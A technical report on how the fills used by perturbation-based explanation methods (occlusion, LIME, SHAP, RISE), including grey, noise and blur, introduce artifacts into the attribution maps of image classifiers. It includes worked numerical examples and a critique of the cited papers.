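# Artifacts from noise filling and clipping in perturbation-based explanations of image classifiers

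## What does an explanation method do when it hides part of an image?

A perturbation-based explanation method explains an image classifier's decision by editing the image. It replaces part of the image with something else, runs the classifier on the edited version and records how much the output changes. For example, if confidence in "dog" collapses when the dog's face is hidden, the face counts as important. Most of these methods present their result as an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which gives each pixel or region a number for its importance. But the replacement can itself affect the classifier's output, and then the map partly reflects the edit. In this context, an artifact is a feature of the edited image that the original lacked and that changes the classifier's output.

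*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) covers 26 existing methods that work by removing parts of the input. Three choices define each method: how it removes a part, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it condenses many measurements into one explanation. The usual image classifier accepts only complete images. If it expects 224 × 224 pixels, every pixel needs a value, so the method has to replace the part it removes with something else. Papers call the replacement the baseline, the reference value or the alternative image; "fill" is a plainer word for all of these.

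### Logits, probabilities and scores

An image classifier is usually a neural network that takes in pixel values, three per pixel for a colour image, and computes one number for each class. These numbers, called logits, can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines the network's label as the class with the largest output.

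A classifier with three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0 gives softmax probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an edit to the image raises the second logit from 1 to 3 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of the first class drops to 0.26, even though its logit is still 2. A fall in a class's probability can therefore mean that the edit removed evidence for that class or that it added evidence for another class.

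In the literature, "score" can mean either the logit or the softmax probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, uses the logit, while most of the image methods below use the softmax probability.

### The editing formula

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, write the edit as

E = X·M + A·(1 − M)

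where X is the original image, M the mask, A the fill and E the edited image that the classifier receives. The multiplication runs pixel by pixel. The mask holds a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel: 1 keeps the original, 0 replaces it with the fill, and anything between mixes the two.

Four grey pixels are enough to see it work, with 0 for black and 1 for white.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
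|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Mask M | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Edited image E, grey fill (A = 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| Edited image E, black fill (A = 0) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With the grey fill, the third pixel is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. The two edited rows use the same image and mask, yet the second pixel is brighter than the original in one and darker in the other.

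Many implementations multiply the image by the mask, which fills the hidden part with zeros. The colour that zero represents depends on the preprocessing. It is black in raw pixel values, but an average colour for networks whose preprocessing subtracts the average of the training images from every input.

### The main methods

Occlusion hides one part of an image at a time with a sliding patch. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, to test whether their network located the object or relied on its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". *Grad-CAM* (2016) compared squares from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels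 and favoured 35 × 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. It also reports that covering some regions raised the score for the class, possibly because those regions contained other, confusing classes.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), hides whole segments of an image. It divides the image into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, and greys out random combinations of them. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the class probability from which segments are visible, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. To keep the result readable, the regression uses only a few segments, ten in the paper's image example, and their coefficients are the explanation. In that example, Google's Inception network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one,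 giving "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" 0.24. The segments LIME selected for "electric guitar" pointed to the fretboard.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features of the input, such as its segments, are the players, and the score is the payoff. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, take every subset S of the other features, measure how much the score changes when feature i joins it, and average the changes:

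φᵢ = sum over all S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features and v(S) is the score with only the features in S visible. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering. Exact computation needs 2^d values of v, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond 20 features, so practical versions use sampling. In principle, v(S) is the average output over the values the hidden features could take, given the visible ones. Lundberg and Lee simplify this by treating hidden and visible features as independent, and then treating the model as linear. With both simplifications, the average becomes the output for a single fill, in which each hidden feature takes its mean value.

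RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation; Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) estimates each pixel's importance without regression. It multiplies the image by thousands of random masks, 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another, and averages the scores over the masks that leave the pixel visible. Each mask starts as a 7 × 7 grid of random zeros and ones, which RISE enlarges smoothly to 224 × 224 and shifts by a random offset, so the hidden areas fade to zero. When a ResNet50 network partly classified a photograph of sheep as cattle, the map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep.

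A method can also search for a mask. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, adjust a 28 × 28 mask over 300 steps of gradient descent so that the edit suppresses the target class while changing as little of the image as possible. The finished mask is the attribution map. Dabkowski and Gal instead train a second network, on 250,000 images for each classifier, to output a mask in one pass without a new search for every image. This network processes more than a hundred images a second.

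### Deletion and preservation

Methods that search for a region can target either the smallest one whose removal destroys the prediction (deletion) or the smallest one that sustains the prediction alone (preservation). The two regions can differ greatly, since an image often contains the same evidence several times. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph of several seals. The classifier is still over 90% confident in "seal" when given only a region containing little more than parts of one seal's face, including the whiskers. The region whose removal destroys the prediction is much larger, because it has to include the other seals.

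The two tasks also expose the classifier to very different amounts of fill. A deletion mask replaces a modest patch of the photograph, while a preservation mask replaces everything except a small region, so the classifier's response to the fill affects the result far more in the preservation task.

### Insertion and deletion tests

Two attribution maps of the same prediction often disagree, and there is no true map to check them against. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two automatic tests that are now widely used. The deletion test removes pixels in steps, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. A good map should make the probability drop early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a canvas without the image's detail and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area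 is better. Both areas lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a classifier gives a four-pixel image a probability of 0.9, and removing pixels one at a time in the order given by one map lowers it to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The area under that curve is about 0.28. With a worse map, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and the area is 0.70. The gaps are smaller on real images. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues reported a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727 for RISE, against 0.142 and 0.662 for a sliding window.

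The deletion and insertion tests both edit the image, so each needs a fill, and their designers chose different ones. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a heavily blurred copy, which creates fewer sharp edges as the test restores regions. They found that the blurred start gave higher scores for every method they compared, so an insertion score is hard to interpret without knowing the fill. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) accordingly defines a separate replacement for each test. It also notes that some studies stop after editing only a fraction of the pixels, as low as 3.6%.

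*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for trusting deletion more than insertion. Deletion starts from the original photograph and stays near it in the early steps, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary canvas, plain black in that paper's experiments, that is far from any image of interest. The argument is fair for the early steps, which matter most when a map is good, but weaker for the later ones, when deletion also gives the classifier a picture made mostly of fill. Using the deletion test to judge RISE raises another problem, because both replace pixels with a constant zero. If a map partly reflects the effect of the black areas on the classifier, it could score well because the test introduces black areas too.

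### The usual fills

| Fill | What the classifier receives in place of the hidden content | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Black, grey or an average colour | The sliding square of Zeiler and Fergus; RISE |
| Noise | Random pixel values, sometimes on top of a random colour | One of three fills in Fong and Vedaldi; part of the training of Dabkowski and Gal |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the same image | The default of Fong and Vedaldi; the insertion test |
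| Cropping | No fill: a rectangle around the region becomes the whole image | The map-quality measure of Dabkowski and Gal |
| Generated content | Content that a generative model produces for the gap | FIDO-CA, a method in the catalogue of Covert and colleagues |

Noise has been used as a fill since at least 2014, when Zhou and colleagues replaced the grey square with a patch of random pixel values, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). Fong and Vedaldi draw an independent Gaussian value for every pixel. Their blur departs slightly from the editing formula because the mask sets how strongly to blur each pixel, up to a standard deviation of 10 pixels, instead of mixing the image with one blurred copy. Cropping departs from the formula further, since the classifier needs an input of fixed size, and Dabkowski and Gal stretch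 the crop to fit without keeping its proportions.

Descriptions of the same method sometimes differ on what replaces the hidden pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues say that LIME greys out a hidden segment, while Lundberg and Lee say it replaces the segment with an average of neighbouring pixels. A reader who wants to reproduce a map has to know which fill produced it.

### The assumption of a neutral fill

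All these procedures treat the change in score as the effect of losing the hidden content. But hiding content also adds a fill and a boundary around it, so this interpretation is right only if the fill is neutral, meaning that these additions don't affect the score. Covert and colleagues call the replacements in occlusion and RISE "neutral values", and Lundberg and Lee describe the reference value of a related method, DeepLIFT, as a typical uninformative background value that the user chooses. In practice, users assume the fill is neutral, and Dabkowski and Gal deny that any of the common fills is.

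Even a fill with no visible oddities determines what the explanation compares the image with. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. If the reference sets both features to 0, each gets half the credit for the output. If it keeps the first at 1 and sets only the second to 0, the second gets all the credit. Neither result is a mistake, because each compares the same input with a different alternative.

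### Adversarial examples and out-of-distribution images

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, sometimes too small for a person to notice, that makes a network give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. An attacker typically creates the change by optimisation, using the network's gradients to find which pixels most affect the output.

An out-of-distribution image is unlike the images in the classifier's training set, which makes the classifier's output less dependable. It doesn't have to be made by an attacker. A street scene with a flat grey square in the middle or a dog's face surrounded by random noise would be out of distribution if the training set contained nothing similar.

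## How can hiding a region add evidence?

Suppose an explanation method hides part of a photograph by painting it flat green. Dabkowski and Gal point out that the classifier may treat the green as evidence of grass and so raise the score of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe". This can happen even if the photograph contains no grass.

Colours that look neutral have the same problem. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) give the examples of black on a car and grey on a house, where the usual fill colours are part of the object and carry information about it. The argument for black is a rule of thumb that inputs near zero are neutral for a simple model. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), a study of how masking shifts predictions towards certain classes, argues that black is still an arbitrary choice if the method hides only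 part of the image or the model has bias terms. These are constants that a network adds to its internal sums, so even an all-zero input can produce evidence for some class.

### Evidence lost and evidence introduced

The original score f(x) and the edited score f(E) aren't enough to separate the two effects. A third quantity is necessary: the average score over everything the hidden region could plausibly contain, given the rest of the image. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, build their method, prediction difference analysis, on this average. Written f̄, it is

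f̄ = sum over possible contents r of P(r | rest of the image) × f(image with r in the region)

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a "dog" logit of 8, and we hide the dog's face. The rest of the picture is consistent with three possibilities: another dog's face, with probability 0.4 and a logit of 8; the face of some other animal, with probability 0.3 and a logit of 4; or a bush in front of the head, with probability 0.3 and a logit of 2. The probability-weighted average is f̄ = 3.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 5, so the region's real content raises the "dog" logit by 3 relative to that average.

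The drop that an explanation method records splits into two parts:

f(x) − f(E) = [f(x) − f̄] − [f(E) − f̄]

The evidence lost is f(x) − f̄, which is how much higher the image scores with its real content than it does on average with plausible content. The introduced evidence is f(E) − f̄, which is how far the edited image scores above or below that average. It includes the effects of the fill, its edges and the mask's shape. A positive value favours the class and makes the drop smaller, while a negative value makes it larger.

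We can compare the face with a patch of plain sky from the same photograph. Filling that patch with any plausible sky leaves the "dog" score at 8, but a grey square there might look like part of a building and lower the score to 4.

| | Object patch | Sky patch |
|---|---|---|
| Original score f(x) | 8 | 8 |
| Average over plausible contents f̄ | 5 | 8 |
| Edited score f(E) | 4.5 | 4 |
| Evidence lost, f(x) − f̄ | 3 | 0 |
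| Introduced evidence, f(E) − f̄ | −0.5 | −4 |
| Recorded drop, f(x) − f(E) | 3.5 | 4 |

The attribution map ranks the sky above the dog's face, although the sky contributed nothing. The artifact accounts for all 4 points of the sky's drop and half a point of the face's.

The opposite error occurs when the fill matches what it covers. If the patch is already the exact grey of the fill, hiding it changes nothing, so f(E) stays at 8 and the drop is zero. With f̄ at 5, the patch contributed 3 points of evidence, and the fill adds the same 3 back. Mucsányi and colleagues note that when SHAP uses a mean-colour fill, a segment of exactly that colour always gets an attribution of zero, however much it matters to the prediction.

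### Why use the average as the reference?

The split is simple algebra and would hold with any number in place of f̄, so its meaning depends on the choice of reference. Covert and colleagues argue that the only way to remove features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability is to average over the conditional distribution of the hidden content given the visible content. If a classifier outputs the probability of a class given a complete image, then the probability given only the visible part must be the average of that output over the possible completions. A grey fill gives the probability of the class when the region really is grey.

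This argument applies to probabilities. An average of logits can't be interpreted the same way, but it is still a usable reference. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore use two measures. For probabilities, they compare log-odds. If the probability of a class is 0.9 with the real content and 0.5 on average without it, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1, and the region's weight of evidence is log₂ 9, or about 3.2. For other outputs, such as logits, they subtract the average from the actual value, which gives the evidence lost in the formula above.

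A class's probability also depends on the other classes' logits, so a map of its probability can differ from a map of its logit. Zintgraf and colleagues show this with a photograph whose top three predicted classes were all types of elephant. The logit maps for the three classes looked alike because the same features support all of them. The probability maps differed, and they showed that the classifier used the ears to distinguish the three types.

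Nobody knows the true distribution of what a hidden region might contain, so f̄ must be estimated. Prediction difference analysis slides a window over the image, 10 × 10 pixels in the main examples. At each position, it draws ten replacements for the window's contents from a multivariate normal distribution conditioned on the surrounding pixels in a 14 × 14 patch. It averages the classifier's outputs over the ten versions, and each pixel's final value is its average over all the windows that covered it. One image took between 20 and 70 minutes, depending on the network. A normal distribution is a crude model of image content and can't generate a bush or another animal, so some introduced evidence probably remains in the estimate. Other methods fill the region with a generative network, such as the one in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal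 and Nguyen, 2019).

Zintgraf and colleagues also tried a less compute-intensive version that ignores a region's surroundings and pastes in patches from the same location in other images. Its maps were less concentrated on the object and overstated the importance of pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. With the conditional version, a region counts as important only if it matters to the class and is hard to guess from its surroundings. The second condition is central to the dispute described below.

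### When do artifacts change the ranking?

Many readers use only the order of regions in an attribution map. For a sliding square, let Lᵢ be the evidence lost at position i and Aᵢ the introduced evidence there, so the recorded drop is Lᵢ − Aᵢ. The difference between two positions is

(Lᵢ − Aᵢ) − (Lⱼ − Aⱼ) = (Lᵢ − Lⱼ) − (Aᵢ − Aⱼ)

If the artifact is the same everywhere, Aᵢ − Aⱼ is zero and the ranking is the same as it would be without artifacts. Had the grey square introduced −4 at both positions in the earlier example, the drops would have been 7 for the face and 4 for the sky, which is the right order. Artifacts reverse the order of two regions when they favour the region with less lost evidence by more than the real difference in lost evidence. In the table, the face loses 3 points more evidence than the sky, but the artifacts favour the sky by 3.5, so the sky ranks above the face.

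An artifact that is the same for every region still distorts the values. A sky patch with a drop of 4 looks moderately important when its value should be zero, and any fixed threshold for importance will select too much or too little. Rescaling the map to the range 0 to 1 removes the constant shift, but also the zero point that separates evidence for the class from evidence against it.

In practice, there is little reason to expect equal artifacts. A grey square creates a strong edge against bright sky but almost none against a road, and it may resemble a window on one background and a stone on another.

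LIME's coefficients behave similarly. Let zᵢ be 1 if segment i is visible and 0 if it is greyed out, and suppose the effects of greying out segments simply add up. Then

score = f(x) − sum over i of (1 − zᵢ)(Lᵢ − Aᵢ)

and a linear regression on the zᵢ gives segment i the coefficient Lᵢ − Aᵢ, the same quantity as the sliding square's drop. An artifact of equal size a for every segment lowers all the coefficients by a and leaves their order intact. For a plain weighted regression on all the segments, the same holds for any artifact that depends only on how many segments are grey, provided the sampling and the weights treat all segments alike. The regression then has no basis for charging the effect to one segment more than another.

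Signs are less robust. If three segments have 3, 0 and −2 points of lost evidence, the third counts against the class. With an artifact of −4 for each, the coefficients become 7, 4 and 2. The order from largest to smallest is unchanged, but the third segment now appears to support the class. The order by absolute size changes because the irrelevant segment moves from last to second, so an explanation that keeps only the two largest coefficients would include it.

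Superpixels also differ in size. If the artifact grows with the grey area, it affects a large uniform segment such as the sky more than a small detailed one, which can change the ranking of segments. The additive model is also an approximation, because hiding two neighbouring segments merges them into one grey shape with no edge between them. A sliding square measures the artifact with the rest of the photograph intact, whereas LIME's coefficient averages it over many partly grey images.

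### Is the response to the fill an error?

So far, this report has treated f̄ as the right standard of comparison and any departure from it as an artifact, but some researchers reject that standard. The disagreement arose over SHAP and concerns what should replace the hidden features. The conditional (or observational) version draws them from their distribution given the visible features, as f̄ does. The interventional (or marginal) version draws them independently of the visible features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

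Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version on causal grounds. They distinguish an object's real features from the numbers fed into the program. The real features may depend on each other, but the program's inputs cause its output, and anyone can change one input while leaving the others alone. The program's response is a fact about the program, even if no real object would have that combination of features.

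Their main example is a model with two inputs that are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The model outputs the first input and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above its average. Conditional Shapley values split this difference equally, 0.25 each, because knowing the second input reveals the first. Interventional values assign all of it to the first input, which correctly reflects what the model computes.

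Hiding one input at a time gives both inputs an importance of zero, although the first completely determines the output. With the first input hidden and the second visible, the only plausible content is 1, so f̄ is 1 and no evidence is lost. Hiding the second input also loses no evidence, because the model doesn't use it. An interventional test would replace the first input with 0 half the time and measure an average drop of 0.5, all of which the decomposition would count as an artifact. Similarly, a dog's left ear that is easy to predict from its right ear can get an importance near zero even if the classifier relies on it heavily. f̄ therefore measures what a region adds to the rest of the picture, which can differ from what the classifier uses.

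Janzing and colleagues also report experiments with linear models, where they take the correct attribution of an input to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. In 1,000 runs on simulated data and 1,000 on smartphone sensor data, interventional values came closer to this standard than conditional ones. But *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that this standard is also the formula for interventional Shapley values in a linear model. The experiments therefore mostly confirm that each method computes what its definition implies, and they support Janzing and colleagues' position less well than the two-input example does.

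Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application, and they test one case on each side. In the first, a bank's model predicts whether applicants will default on a loan, and hypothetical applicants lower their predicted risk by changing as many as ten features to the average value, in the order an explanation ranks them. Interventional rankings reduced the predicted risk much faster. This isn't surprising either, since the test makes the same kind of replacement that the interventional ranking assumes, but it fits the problem of applicants, who can't get a loan by changing a feature the model ignores. Chen and colleagues call interventional explanations "true to the model".

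In the second case, on the biology of leukaemia, the researchers took real expression data for 1,000 genes, made 40 of them the causes of a simulated drug response and trained a sparse linear model to predict it. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because a sparse model tends to use only one gene from a correlated group, and the real cause may be another gene in that group. Here the explanation should be "true to the data". A different linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, did about as well with interventional values. It took seconds to fit, while part of the conditional calculation took six hours. Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations should be true to the model in most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself.

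*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an ongoing debate about when to use each version. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes a way to unify them and notes that the interventional version evaluates the model on out-of-distribution samples.

A grey or noisy fill is an intervention in this sense, so the causal argument supports treating the classifier's response to it as real. But the argument doesn't establish that grey is the right value. Janzing and colleagues say that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only after specifying what the input should be instead. They draw replacements from the data, which a flat grey square usually doesn't resemble.

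### What do readers take a map to mean?

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to unfamiliar fills but concede much of the causal argument. An older objection holds that when a score falls after an edit, nobody can tell whether the lost information or the strangeness of the edited input caused the fall. They reply that, for a single trained model, replacing the features unambiguously caused the change in prediction. Asking what the score would have been if such inputs had been familiar is asking about a different model with different training data.

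Hase and colleagues base their own objection on what people expect from an explanation. They suggest that a typical reader takes an importance map to show how the model learned to treat features as evidence for or against a decision. But training doesn't teach the model how to respond to inputs unlike any in the training data, so its output for them depends heavily on the random starting weights, the order of the training data and settings such as the strength of regularisation. An explanation that uses those outputs conveys a different kind of information than readers expect, a mismatch that Hase and colleagues call social misalignment.

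They illustrate this with a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, a method replaces the word with a special mask token and records the change in the score. Every explanation then compares the model's output for a word with its output for the mask token, which never appeared in the classification training. The output for the mask token is largely an accident of the model's design and settings. Since it is also the same for every word, it acts like the equal artifact above. For a given class, it preserves the order of the words but makes the size and sign of each word's importance unreliable.

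Hase and colleagues work with text, and their argument depends partly on what readers expect. The argument fits images well when the fill is noise or a flat square. The giraffe example is different because the classifier learned to associate green with giraffes from real photographs, and its response to the fill reflects that training. A map that includes this response still misleads anyone who wants to know about the original photograph, so unfamiliar fills can't be the only source of introduced evidence.

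Which view to adopt depends on what the map is for. An engineer who wants to know how a classifier will respond to stickers, dirt on the lens or blocks of dead pixels needs to measure the full effect of such patches, including any evidence they introduce. The same applies to anyone testing which inputs a program uses, provided they report the fill. Someone who wants to know which parts of an unedited photograph led to its label needs the introduced evidence removed, although content that the rest of the picture already implies gets little credit under f̄. In the sky example, painting the patch grey lowers "dog" by 4 points even though the sky did not support the label.

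## What does a classifier respond to in a region filled with noise?

A classifier also responds to random noise, although noise seems to avoid the problem with green and grey fills because it depicts nothing and has no single colour. The response depends on how a method applies the noise. *Mitigating representation bias caused by missing pixels in methane plume detection* (Wasala, 2025) fills gaps in images by drawing each missing pixel from a normal distribution with the median and standard deviation of its channel, which prevents a large gap from becoming a large flat shape.

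### Replacing pixels or adding noise to them

Some methods replace pixels with noise, while others add noise to the existing values. A linear model shows the difference exactly. Its score is w·x + b: it multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, sums the products and adds a constant b. Suppose a method replaces the pixels of a patch with independent random values nᵢ that have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The score then drops by the sum of wᵢ(xᵢ − nᵢ) over the patch. Over many draws,

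expected drop = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − μ)

standard deviation of the drop = σ × √(Σ wᵢ²)

The square root is the length of the weight vector over the patch. On average, noise lowers a linear model's score by the same amount as a flat fill of colour μ, and its only other effect is to make the score vary around that average.

If the method instead adds noise ξᵢ with mean μ, the edited pixel is xᵢ + ξᵢ, and the original pixel values cancel out of the drop, leaving −Σ wᵢξᵢ. The expected drop is −μ Σ wᵢ, which is zero for zero-mean noise and otherwise depends only on μ and the weights.

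For example, the four grey pixels from the first section, with values 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, have a score of 3.4 when the weights are 2, −1, 1 and 3 and b = 0.

| Edit | Expected drop | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with flat grey, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Replace with noise, mean 0.5, σ = 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Add noise, mean 0, σ = 0.2 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Add uniform noise between 0 and 1 | −2.5 | 1.12 |

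In the last row the score rises by 2.5 on average, and it would rise by the same amount if all four pixels had been black. The problem in the second row is that the score change from a single draw typically differs from the expected drop by almost the size of that drop.

Adding noise to an image leaves the original content in it, so it is a poor way to find out what happens when that content is missing. This is true even though real classifiers aren't linear and strong noise can make a pattern unrecognisable to them.

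### Which attribution map does noise favour?

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) use a linear model in *Back to the Baseline* to argue that the fill determines which attribution map does best in the deletion test. They define the deletion score as the sum of the model's scores after each removal, so lower is better. In their Proposition 3.1, the fill is zero, so removing pixel i lowers the model's score by wᵢxᵢ, the pixel's weight times its value. The best order therefore removes the pixels with the largest wᵢxᵢ first. For a linear model, occlusion and RISE give this order, and so do the gradient-based methods Gradient-Input and Integrated Gradients.

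Proposition 3.2 states that when noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is added, the best order starts with the largest weight wᵢ. A plain gradient map, which Picard and colleagues call Saliency, gives this order, as does SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

The second proposition has the order backwards. When the test adds noise with a mean of 0.5 to pixel i, the expected score changes by 0.5wᵢ, and the change remains in all later steps. To keep the sum low, the test should start with the smallest weights, including any negative ones. In the four-pixel example, starting with the largest weight gives expected scores of 4.9, 5.9, 6.4 and 5.9, which sum to 23.1. Starting with the smallest gives 2.9, 3.4, 4.4 and 5.9, which sum to 16.6. The plain gradient map therefore gives the worst possible order. The proof in the appendix reverses an inequality about reordering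 sums. The proof for the zero fill also loses a minus sign, but its conclusion is correct.

Picard and colleagues' experiments replace pixels with noise, so neither version of Proposition 3.2 applies to them. For uniform noise, the best order ranks pixels by wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5), largest first. In the example this gives 1, 2, 3, 4, whereas a zero fill gives 1, 4, 3, 2. Their broader claim still holds, because the fill changes the best map even for a linear model. But a flat grey fill of 0.5 would give the same order as the noise. Apart from variation between random draws, any difference between noise and a flat fill of the same average colour must come from the nonlinear parts of a network.

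### The response of one edge filter

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it, and a ReLU (rectified linear unit) then turns negative sums into zero. The Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, is a simple example:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |

The filter responds positively where the image gets brighter from left to right. Its weights sum to zero, so it doesn't respond to a flat colour. The squares of the weights sum to 12, so the filter's length is √12, or about 3.46.

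If the region contains independent noise with σ = 0.2, the filter's sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 × 3.46, or about 0.69. Positive and negative sums are equally common and would cancel in an average, but the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. For a normal distribution, the average output is then the standard deviation divided by √(2π), or about 0.28 here. The filter gives this average response throughout the noisy region, although the region contains no edges in the usual sense.

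A constant fill produces a response only at the region's border, not inside it. If the fill is 0.3 brighter than its surroundings, the filter's response in the two columns of pixels next to the left edge is (1 + 2 + 1) × 0.3 = 1.2. The response at the right edge is −1.2, which the ReLU sets to zero, though a mirror-image filter would respond there.

The flat fill therefore produces a strong line of responses, while the noise produces weak responses throughout the region. How their totals compare depends on the region's size. For a 20 × 20 square, the responses along the flat fill's left edge add up to 48, and those inside the noise add up to about 90. For a 40 × 40 square, the totals are 96 and about 400, because the border grows with the square's side and the interior grows with its area. Noise also produces a response along the border if its average brightness differs from that of the surroundings.

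### What later layers can make of the noise

Later layers combine responses from many positions. A single response to the noise has a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.40, but the average over 100 non-overlapping positions has a standard deviation of only about 0.04. Later layers can therefore receive nearly the same signal from every draw of the noise, as they would from a consistent texture, even though the individual pixels are unpredictable.

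Edge filters for other directions respond throughout the region too. Gravel, coarse fabric or television static in a photograph could produce a similar combination of responses. If a classifier has learned to associate such a texture with a class, the noise can raise that class's score, much as the green patch raised the score for "giraffe".

Convolutional networks are particularly likely to respond to the noise as a texture because they rely heavily on texture to classify images. Shape bias measures how often a network follows an object's shape when shape and texture indicate different classes, so a value below 0.5 means that the network follows texture more often than shape. For ten convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) reports values from 0.105 for VGG11 to 0.430 for ResNeXt101.

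Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and first apply a linear filter to each one. Zero-mean noise spreads the filter's outputs around the value for a flat patch but doesn't shift their average. The later layers are nonlinear, so the noise can still shift the average of their outputs.

### Noise level, filters and pooling

The edge filter's average response is proportional to the noise's standard deviation, σ. It is 0.14 for σ = 0.1 and about 0.40 for uniform noise from 0 to 1, which has σ = 0.29. Stronger Gaussian noise often exceeds that range, and clipping then changes its distribution. Partial mask values weaken the noise. For example, the editing formula halves σ where the mask is 0.5.

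Other filters suppress noise. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that a filter's average squared output is σ² times its squared length. A 3 × 3 filter that averages its nine pixels has a length of 1/3, so when the noise has σ = 0.2, the filter's output has a standard deviation of only 0.07, a tenth of the Sobel filter's.

Networks also shrink their internal maps by pooling, which summarises each small window in one number. Average pooling lets positive and negative noise cancel, but max pooling keeps the largest value, so its output is positive on average even when the noise has a mean of zero. For four independent normal values with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the expected maximum is 1.03σ. Kim, Kawano and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with each kind of pooling in the first stage and tested them on noisy images from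 five datasets. Average pooling gave higher accuracy on all five, by between 0.7 points on bird species and 15.8 points on aircraft models. The noise in these tests covered the whole image, but the same pooling would process a noise-filled region.

Shrinking an image from 384 to 224 pixels per side also weakens its noise, leaving an estimated 34% of the noise energy per pixel and reducing σ to 58% of its original value. Noise inserted before such a resize is therefore weaker when it reaches the classifier than noise inserted afterwards.

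### Fine and coarse noise

So far every pixel has had its own random value. Coarse noise is made by giving each block of pixels a single value, or by blurring fine noise until neighbouring pixels have similar values. If each 8 × 8 block gets one value with σ = 0.2, the Sobel filter gives no response inside the blocks. Its average response is about 0.45 at the vertical boundaries between blocks and about 0.11 over the whole region, which is less than half the average for fine noise.

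Filters that cover larger areas respond more to coarse noise than to fine noise. Averaging over 8 × 8 pixels reduces the standard deviation of fine noise from 0.2 to 0.025 but leaves that of a coarse block at 0.2. Fine noise mainly affects small edge and texture filters, while coarse noise creates light and dark patches that a classifier could respond to as parts of objects. Blurring the noise therefore changes which filters respond but doesn't make the fill neutral.

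*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a concept such as "smiling" contributes to a prediction by hiding the part of the image that shows it. The fills include noise and noise followed by blur. For each image, the method picks the fill that best removes the concept according to SigLIP, a separate model that relates images to text. This is a reasonable test of whether the concept is gone, but it doesn't test what the fill adds for the classifier under study, whose filters may respond to the noise quite differently from SigLIP.

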